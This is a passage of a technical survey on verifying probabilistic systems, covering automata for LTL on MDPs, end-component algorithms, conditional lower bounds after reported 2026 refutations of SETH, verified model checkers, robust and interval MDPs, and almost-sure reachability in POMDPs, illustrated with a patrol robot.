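The patrol automaton is deterministic, so its current state and the location it reads determine its next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of moves on that run is accepting. Nondeterministic automata are often much smaller, and they work well for systems without chance, where it is enough to find one run and one accepting sequence of moves for it.

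Nondeterministic automata can give wrong answers in an MDP. In the five-state example, the only action of s2 leads to s0 or s1 with probability 0.5 each, so the requirement "the next state is s0 or s1" holds on every run from s2. A nondeterministic automaton for this requirement could start by guessing s0 or s1 and accept if the guess is right. Every run has a right guess, so the automaton is correct. In the product, however, the policy must guess before chance picks the next state. This guess is right half the time, so the product gives a probability of 0.5 instead of 1.

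Model checkers can avoid the problem by making the automaton deterministic. But deterministic automata with Büchi acceptance can't express every LTL requirement. They can't express "From some day on, never again need a person to free the wheels", for example, because no finite history shows that the last such day has passed. Deterministic automata with parity acceptance can express every LTL requirement, which is one reason parity objectives matter in verification.

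Restricted guessing is enough for some questions. In the example, the product gave the wrong value for the probability but correctly showed that it is positive. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) used automata that may guess at first but are deterministic from some point on. These automata correctly determine whether some policy meets a requirement with positive probability. This is enough to check whether a requirement holds with probability one under every policy, because it does exactly when no policy violates it with positive probability.

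Courcoubetis and Yannakakis also showed that checking an MDP takes time polynomial in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Turning the formula into a nondeterministic automaton can add one exponential, and removing the nondeterminism can add another. No algorithm can avoid this growth in general, because the problem is complete for doubly exponential time and the time hierarchy theorem rules out singly exponential algorithms for such problems. For Markov chains, which leave no choices to a policy, their algorithm takes time linear in the size of the chain and singly exponential in the length of the formula. These are worst-case bounds, and the patrol formula needs only four automaton states.

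LTL describes single runs, so a requirement that the robot always be able to return to its dock, whether or not it does, needs branching-time logic. Engineers also use automata to build rewards for reinforcement learning.

### Finding maximal end components

The basic algorithm for finding MECs follows the definition:

1. Split the transition graph into strongly connected components, the largest sets of states in which every state has a path to every other.
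2. In each component, delete the actions that may lead out of it. If there are none, and the component has at least one action, it is a MEC.
3. Repeat both steps on what remains of the components that lost actions.

Each round deletes at least one action and takes time proportional to m, the number of transitions. The fastest algorithms that Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues cite take time proportional to the smaller of n² and m·√m, where n is the number of states.

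For very large models, tools store sets of states as decision diagrams and handle a whole set in one symbolic step. To find components this way, the basic algorithm picks a state v and computes the set F of all states that v can reach. The states in F that can also reach v form the component of v. The algorithm then repeats this separately on the rest of F and on the states outside F. It deletes actions only after finding all components.

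INTERLEAVE deletes actions sooner than the basic algorithm does. If an action may lead from a state outside F into F, it can't belong to any end component, because no path leads from F back out. INTERLEAVE deletes such actions as soon as it has found F. It also deletes states that have no actions left, and actions that may lead to those states. In the patrol product, if INTERLEAVE starts from (C, failed), F consists of the four failed pairs. INTERLEAVE then deletes "shortcut" in (A, seek B), and the other five pairs immediately form a MEC. The basic algorithm would find the component of five pairs, delete "shortcut" because it may leave that component, and then compute the components again.

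Bansal and Singh tested INTERLEAVE inside the model checker Storm on 368 models from a standard benchmark collection, with a limit of 240 seconds per model. They compared it with the basic algorithm and with LOCKSTEP, which has a better worst-case bound. In the table, n is the number of states times the number of actions, and m is n times the number of states.

| Algorithm | Symbolic steps in the worst case | Models solved | Average speed-up of INTERLEAVE on models both solved |
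|---|---|---|---|
| INTERLEAVE | proportional to n² | 168 | |
| Basic | proportional to n² | 149 | 3.81 |
| LOCKSTEP | proportional to n·√m | 128 | 6.41 |

The algorithm with the best bound solved the fewest models. INTERLEAVE solved every model that either of the other two algorithms solved. It solved 19 more models than the basic algorithm and generally used less memory. However, the speed-up is a mean of ratios, so a few very large ratios can raise it considerably. INTERLEAVE was also slower than the basic algorithm on 24 models. None of the three algorithms solved the other 200 models within the time limit.

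### Lower bounds after the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis

For a fixed formula, the running time is polynomial, and the degree of the polynomial matters on models with millions of states. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues gave evidence that some questions about MDPs need roughly quadratic time. Their evidence assumes that certain well-studied problems have no algorithms much faster than the known ones. In autumn 2026, AI systems refuted several such assumptions, including one that these lower bounds relied on.

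The bounds concern requirements with k alternatives, for example that a policy can reach at least one of k goal sets, taken individually, with probability one. The robot cannot meet this requirement from s2 when the goal sets are {s0} and {s1}, because it reaches "s0 or s1" with probability one but neither state individually with probability one. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues finds the MECs once, merges each into a single state, and then takes time proportional to m for each goal set. If k is about as large as m, this comes to roughly m².

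The argument that one can't do much better starts from the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of N vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to find a vector u in one list and a vector v in the other that are orthogonal, meaning that they have no 1 in the same position. The obvious method compares all N² pairs. In the corresponding MDP, the policy first chooses a vector u, and chance then picks a position where u has a 1. Each v has a goal set consisting of the positions where v has a 0. The policy reaches the goal set of v with probability one exactly if u and v are orthogonal. The MDP is about as large as the two lists, so an MDP algorithm substantially faster than m² would also solve the vector problem substantially faster than N².

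The orthogonal vectors conjecture rules this out. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) states its current form, which is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem for n vectors of length c·log n in time proportional to n^(2 − ε). The best-known evidence for the conjecture was that it follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH implies that no algorithm substantially beats exhaustive search for all k on k-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have at most k parts each.

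The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI published an algorithm in October 2026 that solves k-SAT in subexponential time for every fixed k, which refutes both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic independently refuted the weaker hypothesis in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered.

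Chatterjee and colleagues based their bounds on either of two assumptions. The entries below show which bounds are available for MDPs.

| Question with k alternatives | Bound near m², from orthogonal vectors (formerly also SETH) | Bound near k·n², from Boolean matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Meet one of k reachability, safety, Büchi or coBüchi objectives with probability one | yes | yes |
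| Rabin objectives: for one of k pairs of sets, visit one set infinitely often and the other finitely often | yes | yes |
| Visit at least one of k single states only finitely often | yes | no |

The lower bounds near m² no longer follow from SETH, but they still follow, by reduction, from the orthogonal vectors conjecture. That conjecture may still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Computational Complexity points out for SETH. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two other central hypotheses but explicitly excludes orthogonal vectors from the problems its method speeds up. The fastest algorithms it cites for orthogonal vectors improve on N² by less than any fixed power of N.

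The reduction also works for longer vectors, for which the hyperclique hypothesis, about finding cliques in hypergraphs, used to give separate evidence of hardness. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm that came almost entirely from AI. The main remaining evidence for the orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no one has found a fast enough algorithm, and that is weaker evidence than it was before faster algorithms were found for so many similar problems within weeks. The same question takes linear time on ordinary graphs, so the last row of the table now depends on this conjecture alone for its claim that chance makes the question harder.

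The bounds near k·n² assume, instead of SETH, that no "combinatorial" algorithm (one that avoids fast matrix multiplication) multiplies Boolean matrices in substantially less than cubic time. Fischer notes that the recent refutations all used algebraic algorithms, so they do not contradict this assumption. Because the assumption covers only combinatorial algorithms, the bounds leave open whether an algebraic method could solve the MDP problems faster.

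None of this makes an existing MDP algorithm wrong or slower, and it doesn't provide a faster one. The new k-SAT algorithm has no practical use so far either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the algorithm's better version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

### Who checks the checker?

A model checker is a large program that may contain errors. Schäffeler's doctoral thesis, *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Technical University of Munich, 2025), collects examples. The Modest tool's implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on a small percentage of models. The published pseudocode of sound value iteration, which is meant to guarantee correct bounds, contains a mistake that shows up on only one model in the standard benchmark collection,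 so testing alone would be unlikely to find it. Rounding and errors in external software, such as solvers for linear programs, cause further problems.

Schäffeler proves algorithms correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by machine, and derives executable programs from the proofs. The verified algorithms include value iteration and policy iteration for planning, with exact arithmetic. For model checking, Schäffeler and coauthors verified interval iteration. Their program uses floating-point numbers for speed but rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the true probability always lies between them.

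A verified program of this kind replaces the unverified one. The alternative is to keep the fast unverified tool and check its answers. The certificate checker of Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, also part of the thesis, does this for results from Storm. The team used it to certify reference results for the benchmark collection.

These model-checking results cover reachability and expected rewards. Checking an LTL requirement first involves translating it into an automaton and finding good end components, and an error in either step would make a certified reachability result irrelevant. A positive answer for a Büchi objective is easy to certify without trusting the search for end components. The region, policy and distances that certify almost-sure reachability are enough, provided that the actions chosen in target states also never lead out of the region. The translation still needs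 its own proof, because the certificate does not show that the automaton matches the formula.

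## When the transition probabilities are learned or uncertain

A correct checker proves properties of the model, but the model's probabilities are often estimates. The 0.1 for "try" on the ramp, for example, might come from a few hundred test runs.

The winning region of a finite MDP depends only on the transition graph, so errors in the transition probabilities don't change it as long as the model has the right set of possible transitions. Under the same condition, a finite-memory policy that wins with probability one in the model also does so in the true MDP. The policy turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain, and the errors don't change the chain's graph, which determines the sets of states that can recur forever.

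Whether a policy with infinite memory meets its objective almost surely can depend on the values of the transition probabilities. In an example from Doyen and Guha, the controller tries to reach c, falls back on d after each failed stretch of attempts, and should almost surely visit d only finitely often. Let the i-th stretch last 2·log₂ i attempts, rounded up. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, the i-th stretch fails with probability at most 1/i². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the controller almost surely falls back only finitely often. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the i-th stretch fails with probability roughly 1/i^0.3. These probabilities have an infinite sum, and the controller almost surely falls back infinitely often.

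### A risk that the model leaves out

The patrol robot meets its requirement with probability one by going left, right and back, because none of these actions leads to the stairwell in the model. Suppose that the real robot has a one-in-a-million chance of rolling into the stairwell on each visit to the hall, whichever way it turns. The probability that it avoids the stairwell for n visits is 0.999999ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so the real robot almost surely fails eventually. The probability that it has failed after a million visits, or just under two years at one visit a minute, is about 63%.

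A lower threshold gives no protection on the patrol, just as it gave none with the shortcut that the robot could not avoid. But on the ramp, leaving out a one-in-a-billion risk hardly affected the probability of success. The effect depends on how often the robot takes the risk. If the missing transition has probability ε and the robot takes the action N times on average in the model, the omission adds at most ε·N to the probability of failure. N is 10 for the ramp and infinite for the patrol.

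A model can also contain a transition that the real robot can't make. This is harmless for safety, because the real robot has fewer ways to fail than the model. But it matters for reachability, because if "try" can never succeed, a robot that always tries will never reach g.

### What samples can show about the support

One observation proves that a transition is possible, but no finite number of samples can rule out a transition that hasn't been seen. If a transition has probability p, the probability of missing it in n independent samples of the action is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p samples.

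| Probability of the transition | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million |

These figures are for one transition. Sampling every action 9,899 times gives at least a 95% chance of seeing all of 1,000 transitions, if each has probability 0.001 or more. The robot also has to reach the states where it can take these actions, and it may seldom visit some of them.

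To rule out unseen transitions, an engineer has to assume a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If the bound is 0.001, a possible transition has less than a 5% chance of not appearing in 2,995 samples. The bound can't come from the same data, but it might come from the design, for instance when the only randomness is a coin toss in the software.

Brázdil and colleagues make this assumption for systems that an algorithm can only sample. At each step, their algorithm observes the current state and the available actions, picks an action and observes the next state. It can also return to the start at any time. It receives an upper bound on the number of actions and a positive lower bound on the transition probabilities.

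The lower bound is necessary because reachability has no deadline. Suppose a robot is in a state where it can only wait. In one version of the system, it waits forever. In another, each step takes it to the goal with probability one in a billion. A million-step test has a 99.9% chance of looking the same in both versions, yet the probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A requirement with a deadline of a hundred steps would not need the lower bound, because repeated runs of that length would show how often the robot succeeds.

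End components cause the same difficulty, because the algorithm has no access to the graph. It follows a run for 2i³ steps and collects the actions that occurred at least i times. Brázdil and colleagues prove that these actions form an end component with high probability if i is large enough, but the required size depends on the lower bound. For a policy with three state-action pairs and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, their formula guarantees 95% confidence only when i is about 1.7 million, which means a run of about 9 × 10¹⁸ steps. They call their bounds "rather impractical" and present the algorithm as a proof that such guarantees are possible. Knowledge of the particular system, or tighter statistics, would reduce these numbers.

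The algorithm returns an interval that contains the highest probability of success with, say, 95% confidence. Such an interval cannot distinguish 1 from 0.9999999. A probability-one question is better answered by using the samples and the lower bound to find the support, and then searching the graph. The result has the form "with 95% confidence, this policy reaches the goal with probability one", where the confidence refers to the data and the probability refers to the robot's future runs.

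### Robust MDPs

In a robust MDP, an engineer specifies a set of distributions for each state and action instead of a single estimate. The set might contain all distributions within some distance of the estimate. At each step, the controller picks an action, and an adversary who sees the state and the action picks a distribution from the set. The adversary may also use the history. A policy counts as winning with probability one if it does so against every adversary. The controller sees the state, unlike in a robust POMDP.

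The adversary is often too powerful. A ramp's slipperiness, for example, affects several probabilities at once and doesn't change in response to the robot's actions. Parametric MDPs preserve such links between probabilities, and supermartingale certificates can handle some of these models. But a guarantee against the stronger adversary covers all these cases.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, give algorithms for the probability-one question. The adversary may have infinitely many distributions to choose from, so the algorithms can't go through them one by one. They only need the answers to two yes-or-no questions about a state s and a set of states B:

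- Can the controller force a chance of entering B? It can if some action gives B positive probability under every distribution in its set.
- Can the adversary force a chance of entering B? It can if, for every action, some distribution in the set gives B positive probability.

Asadi and colleagues call a procedure that answers one of these questions an oracle. To leave the controller no chance of entering B, the adversary has to move all of B's probability elsewhere. For a set defined by a distance, the oracle computes the smallest change that does this and checks whether it is within the permitted distance. For a set defined by linear inequalities, the oracle checks whether a system of inequalities has a solution. Both computations take polynomial time.

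The algorithm builds a positive attractor by calling an oracle repeatedly. For the controller's attractor of the goal, it starts with the goal states and keeps adding every state from which the controller can ensure a positive probability of entering the current set, until no more states qualify. The final set contains exactly the states from which some policy reaches the goal with positive probability against every adversary. The adversary's attractor uses the other oracle.

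The reachability algorithm has the same shape as the deletion loop for ordinary MDPs:

1. Compute the controller's attractor of the goal, and let B be the set of states outside it. In B, the adversary can keep the controller away from the goal for ever.
2. If B is empty, stop. The controller wins from every remaining state.
3. Otherwise, delete the adversary's attractor of B and every action that may lead to it under some permitted distribution. Go back to step 1.

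Suppose the adversary in the five-state example with the ramp can change each distribution by a limited L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) but can't add new transitions. Lowering the success probability of "try" from 0.1 to 0 also raises the probability of sliding back by 0.1, so it requires an L1 distance of 0.2.

| Permitted distance | Lowest success probability of "try" | Winning region |
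|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | s0 and g |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | s0 and g |
| 0.19 | 0.005 | s0 and g |
| 0.2 | 0 | g |

In the first three rows, the algorithm deletes the same states as the ordinary loop. At a distance of 0.2, the second pass also deletes s0, because "try" is the only action left there and the adversary can make it fail every time. At 0.19, the robot still wins with probability one, but it may need 200 attempts on average.

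If the adversary can add transitions, any positive distance breaks the guarantee, because the adversary can give the pit a tiny probability under every action in s0, s1 and s2, and the first pass then deletes all three. Asadi and colleagues note that with plain distance sets the adversary can always create a positive probability of entering any set of states, and that other researchers also use sets that can't enlarge the support. A robust MDP therefore doesn't solve the problem of missing transitions. The engineer still has to decide which transitions are possible, and can include the doubtful ones in the sets.

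### Why almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide

Limit-sure success means that policies can bring the probability of success as close to one as desired. This is generally weaker than almost-sure success, but Asadi and colleagues prove that the two coincide in their models. They assume that the sets of distributions are compact, which here means that each set includes its boundary.

If every distribution in a compact set gives B positive probability, then one of them gives B the lowest probability, so that lowest probability is positive. The model has finitely many states, actions and sets B, so one positive bound p works for all of them. From any state that remains after the loop, a memoryless deterministic policy reaches the goal within n steps with probability at least pⁿ, where n is the number of states. The policy therefore reaches the goal with probability one, as in an ordinary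 MDP.

Compactness likewise lets the adversary keep the probability of failure from a deleted state above a fixed positive number against every policy, so no sequence of policies can bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to one.

### Parity objectives against an adversary

In an ordinary MDP, a controller wins a parity objective by reaching a good end component and making all its states recur. In a robust MDP, the adversary also influences which states recur. Asadi and colleagues therefore adapt Zielonka's 1998 recursive algorithm for games without chance. Let d be the highest number on any state, plus one if that number is odd.

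1. Compute the controller's attractor of the states with number d. In the set B of all other states, the adversary can avoid d for ever.
2. Consider B on its own, and allow the adversary only distributions that stay inside B. Find the states from which the adversary can make the highest recurring number odd with probability one. This is the same kind of problem with the roles exchanged and d lowered by one, so the algorithm calls itself.
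3. If there are such states, delete the adversary's attractor of them and start again. If there are none, the controller wins from every remaining state.

If a run keeps returning to the controller's attractor, then with probability one it visits states with number d infinitely often, so its highest recurring number is even. If it stops returning, it stays in B, where the adversary cannot win with probability one from any state. The controller therefore has a positive probability of success from every remaining state. Asadi and colleagues prove that if a memoryless deterministic policy succeeds from every state with at least some fixed positive probability, then it succeeds from every state with probability one.

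Their example is a chain of states, here called c1 to c4, with a fifth state c5 to one side. From c1, c2 and c3, the action "go" leads either to the next state in the chain or to c5. The adversary can set the probability of each outcome between about 0.36 and 0.64. The controller can also stay in c1 and c2, and must stay in c4 and c5. States c2 and c4 have the number 1 and the others have 2.

The attractor of the states with number 2 contains every state except c4, where the adversary wins. The algorithm deletes c4 and c3, whose only action may lead to c4. This removes "go" from c2, which can now only repeat the number 1, so the next round deletes c2. That removes "go" from c1, but c1 has the number 2 and the controller can stay there forever. The winning states are c1 and c5. If the task were to reach c5, the controller could win only from c5.

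With n states, the reachability algorithm makes at most about n³ oracle calls and the parity algorithm about n^(d+2). The parity bound is polynomial for any fixed d, which covers Büchi, coBüchi and reach-avoid objectives. A variant of the parity algorithm needs only about n^(log d) calls, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Asadi and colleagues describe finding a fully polynomial algorithm as a major open problem, even for games in which two players take turns.

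### How the algorithms perform

Asadi and colleagues tested a Python prototype with a limit of 60 seconds per instance. In the Frozen Lake models, an agent crosses a slippery grid of up to 80 by 80 cells, some of which are holes. The QComp models come from a standard benchmark collection and have at most 10,000 states. The team compared the prototype with a policy iteration method that turns the robust MDP into a stochastic game. That method can't handle sets defined by L2 (Euclidean) distance, because these are not polytopes. L∞ distance is the largest change in any single probability.

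| Distance | Reachability instances | Solved by the new algorithm | Solved by policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 144 | 143 | 38 |
| L2 | 144 | 143 | not applicable |
| L∞ | 144 | 140 | 43 |
| Total | 432 | 426 | 81 |

Of the instances that both methods could attempt, the new algorithm solved 283 and policy iteration solved 81. Where both succeeded, the new algorithm took about 0.1 seconds on average and policy iteration took more than six. Part of this advantage comes from solving an easier problem. Policy iteration computes a long-run average reward for every state, while the probability-one question only requires a yes or no. The team encoded that question for policy iteration by giving a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal.

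Some of the sets were also very large. Two distributions can differ by at most 1 in L∞ distance and about 1.41 in L2 distance, but the tests permitted distances up to 1.5. On some QComp models, the adversary could therefore choose any distribution on the permitted states. The counts measure the algorithm's speed but not how often a useful guarantee holds under realistic uncertainty.

In the parity tests, the agent had to alternate forever between resources on the left and right edges of a Frozen Lake grid of up to 50 by 50 cells. The basic algorithm solved all 135 instances, and the variant with the better worst-case bound solved 120. The better bound helps when the parity condition uses many different numbers, but this task needs only two.

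### When a probability can come arbitrarily close to zero

The guarantee can fail if the sets don't include their boundaries, even if every transition remains possible at every step. Suppose the robot's wheels wear out on the ramp, so each attempt is half as likely to succeed as the one before. The first succeeds with probability 0.1, the second with 0.05, and so on. Every attempt has some chance of success, but the probability that the robot ever succeeds is only about 0.19.

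*Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (Sproston, 2018) studies Markov chains in which each transition has an interval of possible probabilities instead of a single number. An interval Markov chain has no controller, so it can describe a robot whose policy is already fixed. The intervals can be open, such as (0, 1), which excludes 0 and 1. A transition with this interval is always possible, but its probability has no positive lower bound.

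In Sproston's example, a state leads to the goal with a probability in (0, 1) and otherwise to itself. The meaning of the model depends on when the probability is chosen:

- If it is unknown but fixed, the chain reaches the goal with probability one, because 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ tends to one for every fixed λ > 0.
- If an adversary chooses it afresh at each visit, it can pick 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The chain then reaches the goal with a probability of only about 0.71. By starting with smaller numbers, the adversary can push this as close to zero as it likes, though never to zero itself.

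The adversary needs memory for this because it has to count the visits. For the closed intervals that most researchers use, Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* that both interpretations give the same highest and lowest reachability probabilities.

Earlier work on open intervals replaced them with closed ones that have the same endpoints. This approximates probabilities well when the adversary chooses the transition probabilities at each visit, but it can change the answer to a qualitative question. For example, replacing (0, 1) with [0, 1] allows a transition probability of 0, and the chain then never reaches the goal. If the transition probability is fixed, the lowest probability of reaching the goal falls from 1 to 0.

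Sproston works with the open intervals directly and asks which sets of transitions can form the support of a permitted distribution. Every transition outside such a set must have an interval that contains 0, and the upper endpoints of the intervals inside it must add up to more than 1, or to exactly 1 if those intervals include their upper endpoints. A state with ten outgoing transitions can have up to 1,023 supports, so the algorithms check these conditions as needed instead of listing every support.

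Each interpretation has four questions: whether the probability of reaching the goal is 0 for some choice of the numbers, 0 for every choice, 1 for some choice, or 1 for every choice. Sproston's algorithms answer all eight exactly in polynomial time. Seven of the algorithms resemble the usual graph searches. The eighth decides whether the chain reaches the goal with probability 1 however the adversary chooses at each visit. For this one, Sproston adapts the definition of an end component, because an adversary can trap a run in a set of states with positive probability if it can make leaving the set arbitrarily unlikely.

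### Thresholds in robust MDPs

Threshold questions appear to be harder than probability-one questions in robust MDPs, although both are decidable. In *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026), Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues compute exact probabilities for parity objectives when linear inequalities define the uncertainty sets. This covers sets based on L1 and L∞ distances, but not L2.

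If the controller's policy is fixed and memoryless, only the adversary has choices, and the computation takes polynomial time. The algorithm first finds the end components in which the adversary can make the highest recurring number odd. It then computes the highest probability with which the adversary can reach one of them. As with ordinary MDPs, a qualitative analysis first identifies the states where this probability is 0 or 1. A linear program then finds the adversary's best choice, using as variables the expected number of visits to each state and the expected number of uses of each transition. The ratio of uses to visits is a transition probability, so it must satisfy the inequalities for that state. Multiplying these inequalities by the number of visits makes them linear in the variables.

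The algorithm looks for the best policy by policy iteration, switching to actions with a higher worst-case value. These switches can run out before it finds the best policy. Suppose a robot must keep returning to the hall, but its current policy is to stay in room A forever once it gets there. Its probability of success is 0 from every state. Leaving A leads to the hall, which also has value 0 under this policy, so the switch seems to bring no gain. Yet a robot that always left A would succeed with probability one. When no ordinary switch helps, the algorithm therefore runs the almost-sure parity algorithm on each group of states with equal values to find such improvements.

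The algorithm uses polynomial memory but takes exponential time in the worst case. The threshold problem is in both NP and coNP, so positive and negative answers both have short proofs. It is also at least as hard as the corresponding problem for turn-based stochastic parity games. Finding a polynomial-time algorithm for those games was a long-standing open problem when Asadi and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

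The experiments compared this algorithm with an explicit translation into a stochastic game, with a time limit of 120 seconds. In the random and warehouse models, the number of possible next states grew with the size of the model. The new algorithm was between ten and a hundred times faster on the largest of these models that both could solve, and it handled up to about 1,200 states. On Frozen Lake, where each action has at most three outcomes, the translation was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states. With so few outcomes, each set has few corners, so the resulting game is hardly larger than the original model.

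## Hidden states: why probability one can be decided and a threshold cannot

A real robot rarely sees its exact state, because the readings from its cameras, microphones and wheel sensors may fit several states. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding a finite set of signals to an MDP. After each action, the next state and a signal are drawn together at random, and the controller receives only the signal. A policy can therefore depend only on past actions and signals, so it must treat two histories alike if they differ only in their states.

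Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors, with its charging dock behind one and a flight of stairs behind the other. In state L the dock is on the left, in state R it is on the right, and at the start each has probability 0.5. The robot can go through either door, or stay and listen for the hum of the dock. The correct door leads to the goal g and the wrong one to the pit x. The robot could have either of two microphones:

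- The intermittent microphone identifies the correct door with probability 0.2 each time the robot listens, and otherwise picks up nothing. It is never wrong.
- The noisy microphone names a door every time, and names the correct one with probability 0.8.

With the intermittent microphone, the robot can wait until it hears the dock and then go there. It listens five times on average and succeeds with probability one. With the noisy microphone, the robot can achieve any success probability below one, such as 0.99, but no policy succeeds with probability one.

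### Beliefs

A belief is a probability distribution over the states, given the actions and signals so far. When the controller takes action a and receives signal z, Bayes' rule turns its belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s)·P(s′, z | s, a) / P(z | b, a)

Here P(s′, z | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ and produces z. The denominator is the total probability of z, the sum of the numerators over all s′.

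With the noisy microphone, a report of "left" raises the belief in L from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. A second "left" raises it to about 0.94, while a "right" returns it to 0.5. Each report multiplies or divides the odds by four, so the belief depends only on how many more reports one side has than the other. With a lead of five reports, the odds are 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1. A robot that listens until one side has this lead and then goes through that door succeeds with probability 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. It needs just over eight reports on average.

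If the robot waits for a lead of k, it succeeds with probability 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ + 1). This tends to one as k grows, so the robot can succeed limit-surely, but not almost surely, because any policy that ever goes through a door has some chance of choosing the wrong one, and a policy that never does also fails.

The controller can always compute its own belief, so we can treat the belief as a visible state. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) describes the resulting belief MDP. Its states are beliefs, and an action leads from a belief b to each possible next belief b′ with the probability of the signal that produces b′. The belief MDP has the same success probabilities as the POMDP, but it is generally infinite. With the noisy microphone, for example, the robot's belief in L can be 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ + 1) for any integer k.

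In the belief MDP, the risk of choosing the wrong door is 1/(4ᵏ + 1), which has no positive minimum because the robot can always listen for longer. Limit-sure and almost-sure success can therefore differ here, although they coincide in finite MDPs.

### Why the support is enough for probability one

The support of a belief is the set of states that the controller has not ruled out. Whether some policy succeeds with probability one depends only on this set. A fixed policy's probability of failure from a belief is the average of its failure probabilities from the individual states, weighted by the belief. This average is zero exactly if the policy fails with probability zero from every state in the support. Therefore, a policy that succeeds with probability one from one belief also does so from every other belief with the same support.

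Whether a strategy meets a threshold depends on the probabilities in the belief. A robot that goes straight through the left door succeeds with probability 0.99 if its belief in L is 0.99, and with probability 0.5 if its belief in L is 0.5, although both beliefs have the support {L, R}.

The controller can also update the support without knowing any probabilities. When it takes action a and receives signal z, the new support contains every state that could follow from some state in the old support. Supports are non-empty subsets of the states, so a POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 of them. They are the states of a finite MDP, called the belief-support MDP. If the controller can recognise the goal, running the deletion loop for ordinary MDPs on this MDP finds the winning region.

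For the robot at the doors, the possible supports are {L, R}, {L}, {R}, {g} and {x}. The loop deletes {x}. It also deletes the actions of going through a door from {L, R}, because either door may lead to the pit. With the intermittent microphone, listening may lead from {L, R} to {L}, where the left door leads to {g}, so the loop keeps {L, R}. With the noisy microphone, listening never changes the support, because the robot may hear either report in either state. No path leads from {L, R} to {g}, so the loop deletes {L, R}.

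Overlooking a rare error in the intermittent microphone would make the positive answer wrong, just as omitting a transition from the model would. If one report in a million gave the wrong door, no report would rule out a state, so no policy would succeed with probability one.

Some goals are harder to recognise than a dock. Suppose a robot has to send a distress message, and only one of its two radio channels works. Each message on the working channel gets through with probability 0.5, and the robot gets no reply. If it keeps alternating between the channels, a message gets through with probability one. But the robot never finds out, so its support never shrinks to the goal.

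An algorithm can cover such cases by tracking pairs of the true state and the support. The deletion loop works as before, except that it deletes a whole support if at least one state in it cannot reach the goal by any sequence of the remaining actions. A policy that picks at random among the remaining actions then succeeds with probability one. Without randomisation, a policy that knew only the support would use the same channel for every message after the first, because the support stays the same from then on.

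### The cost of tracking supports

The number of pairs is exponential in the number of states, so the algorithm takes exponential time. In *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) proved that almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-hard, which means that every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to it in polynomial time. By the time hierarchy theorem, some of those problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, so almost-sure reachability has none either. This lower bound would hold even if P equalled NP, because it depends on no unproved hypothesis, unlike the bounds for MDPs that lost support when the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted.

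The policies can also be large, since in the worst case they need exponentially many memory states. A POMDP with 30 states has more than a billion supports. Many of these may be unreachable in a given model, and Junges and colleagues use SAT solvers to find large winning regions without building the whole belief-support MDP.

Deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with positive probability is much easier. As with an ordinary MDP, it takes one search of the original graph. If there is a path to the goal, a policy that picks all actions at random follows it with positive probability, without needing signals or memory.

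For other questions, the belief-support MDP can give wrong answers. In an example from Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, a system without choices moves from state 0 to state 1 or state 2. It stays in 2 forever, but from 1 it may move to an unsafe state 3, which produces a visible alarm. The other three states look alike. The system stays safe with positive probability because it may go to 2. But in the belief-support MDP, each step from {1, 2} has a fixed chance of leading to {3}, so the alarm eventually sounds with probability one. This is wrong because each step without an alarm makes state 2 more likely, while the support remains {1, 2}.

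Their algorithm solves the problem by letting the controller guess its state. The controller can stay safe forever with positive probability if and only if it has some chance of safely reaching a state from which it could stay safe with probability one if it knew it was there. It can then act as if it were in that state.

### Why no algorithm decides every threshold

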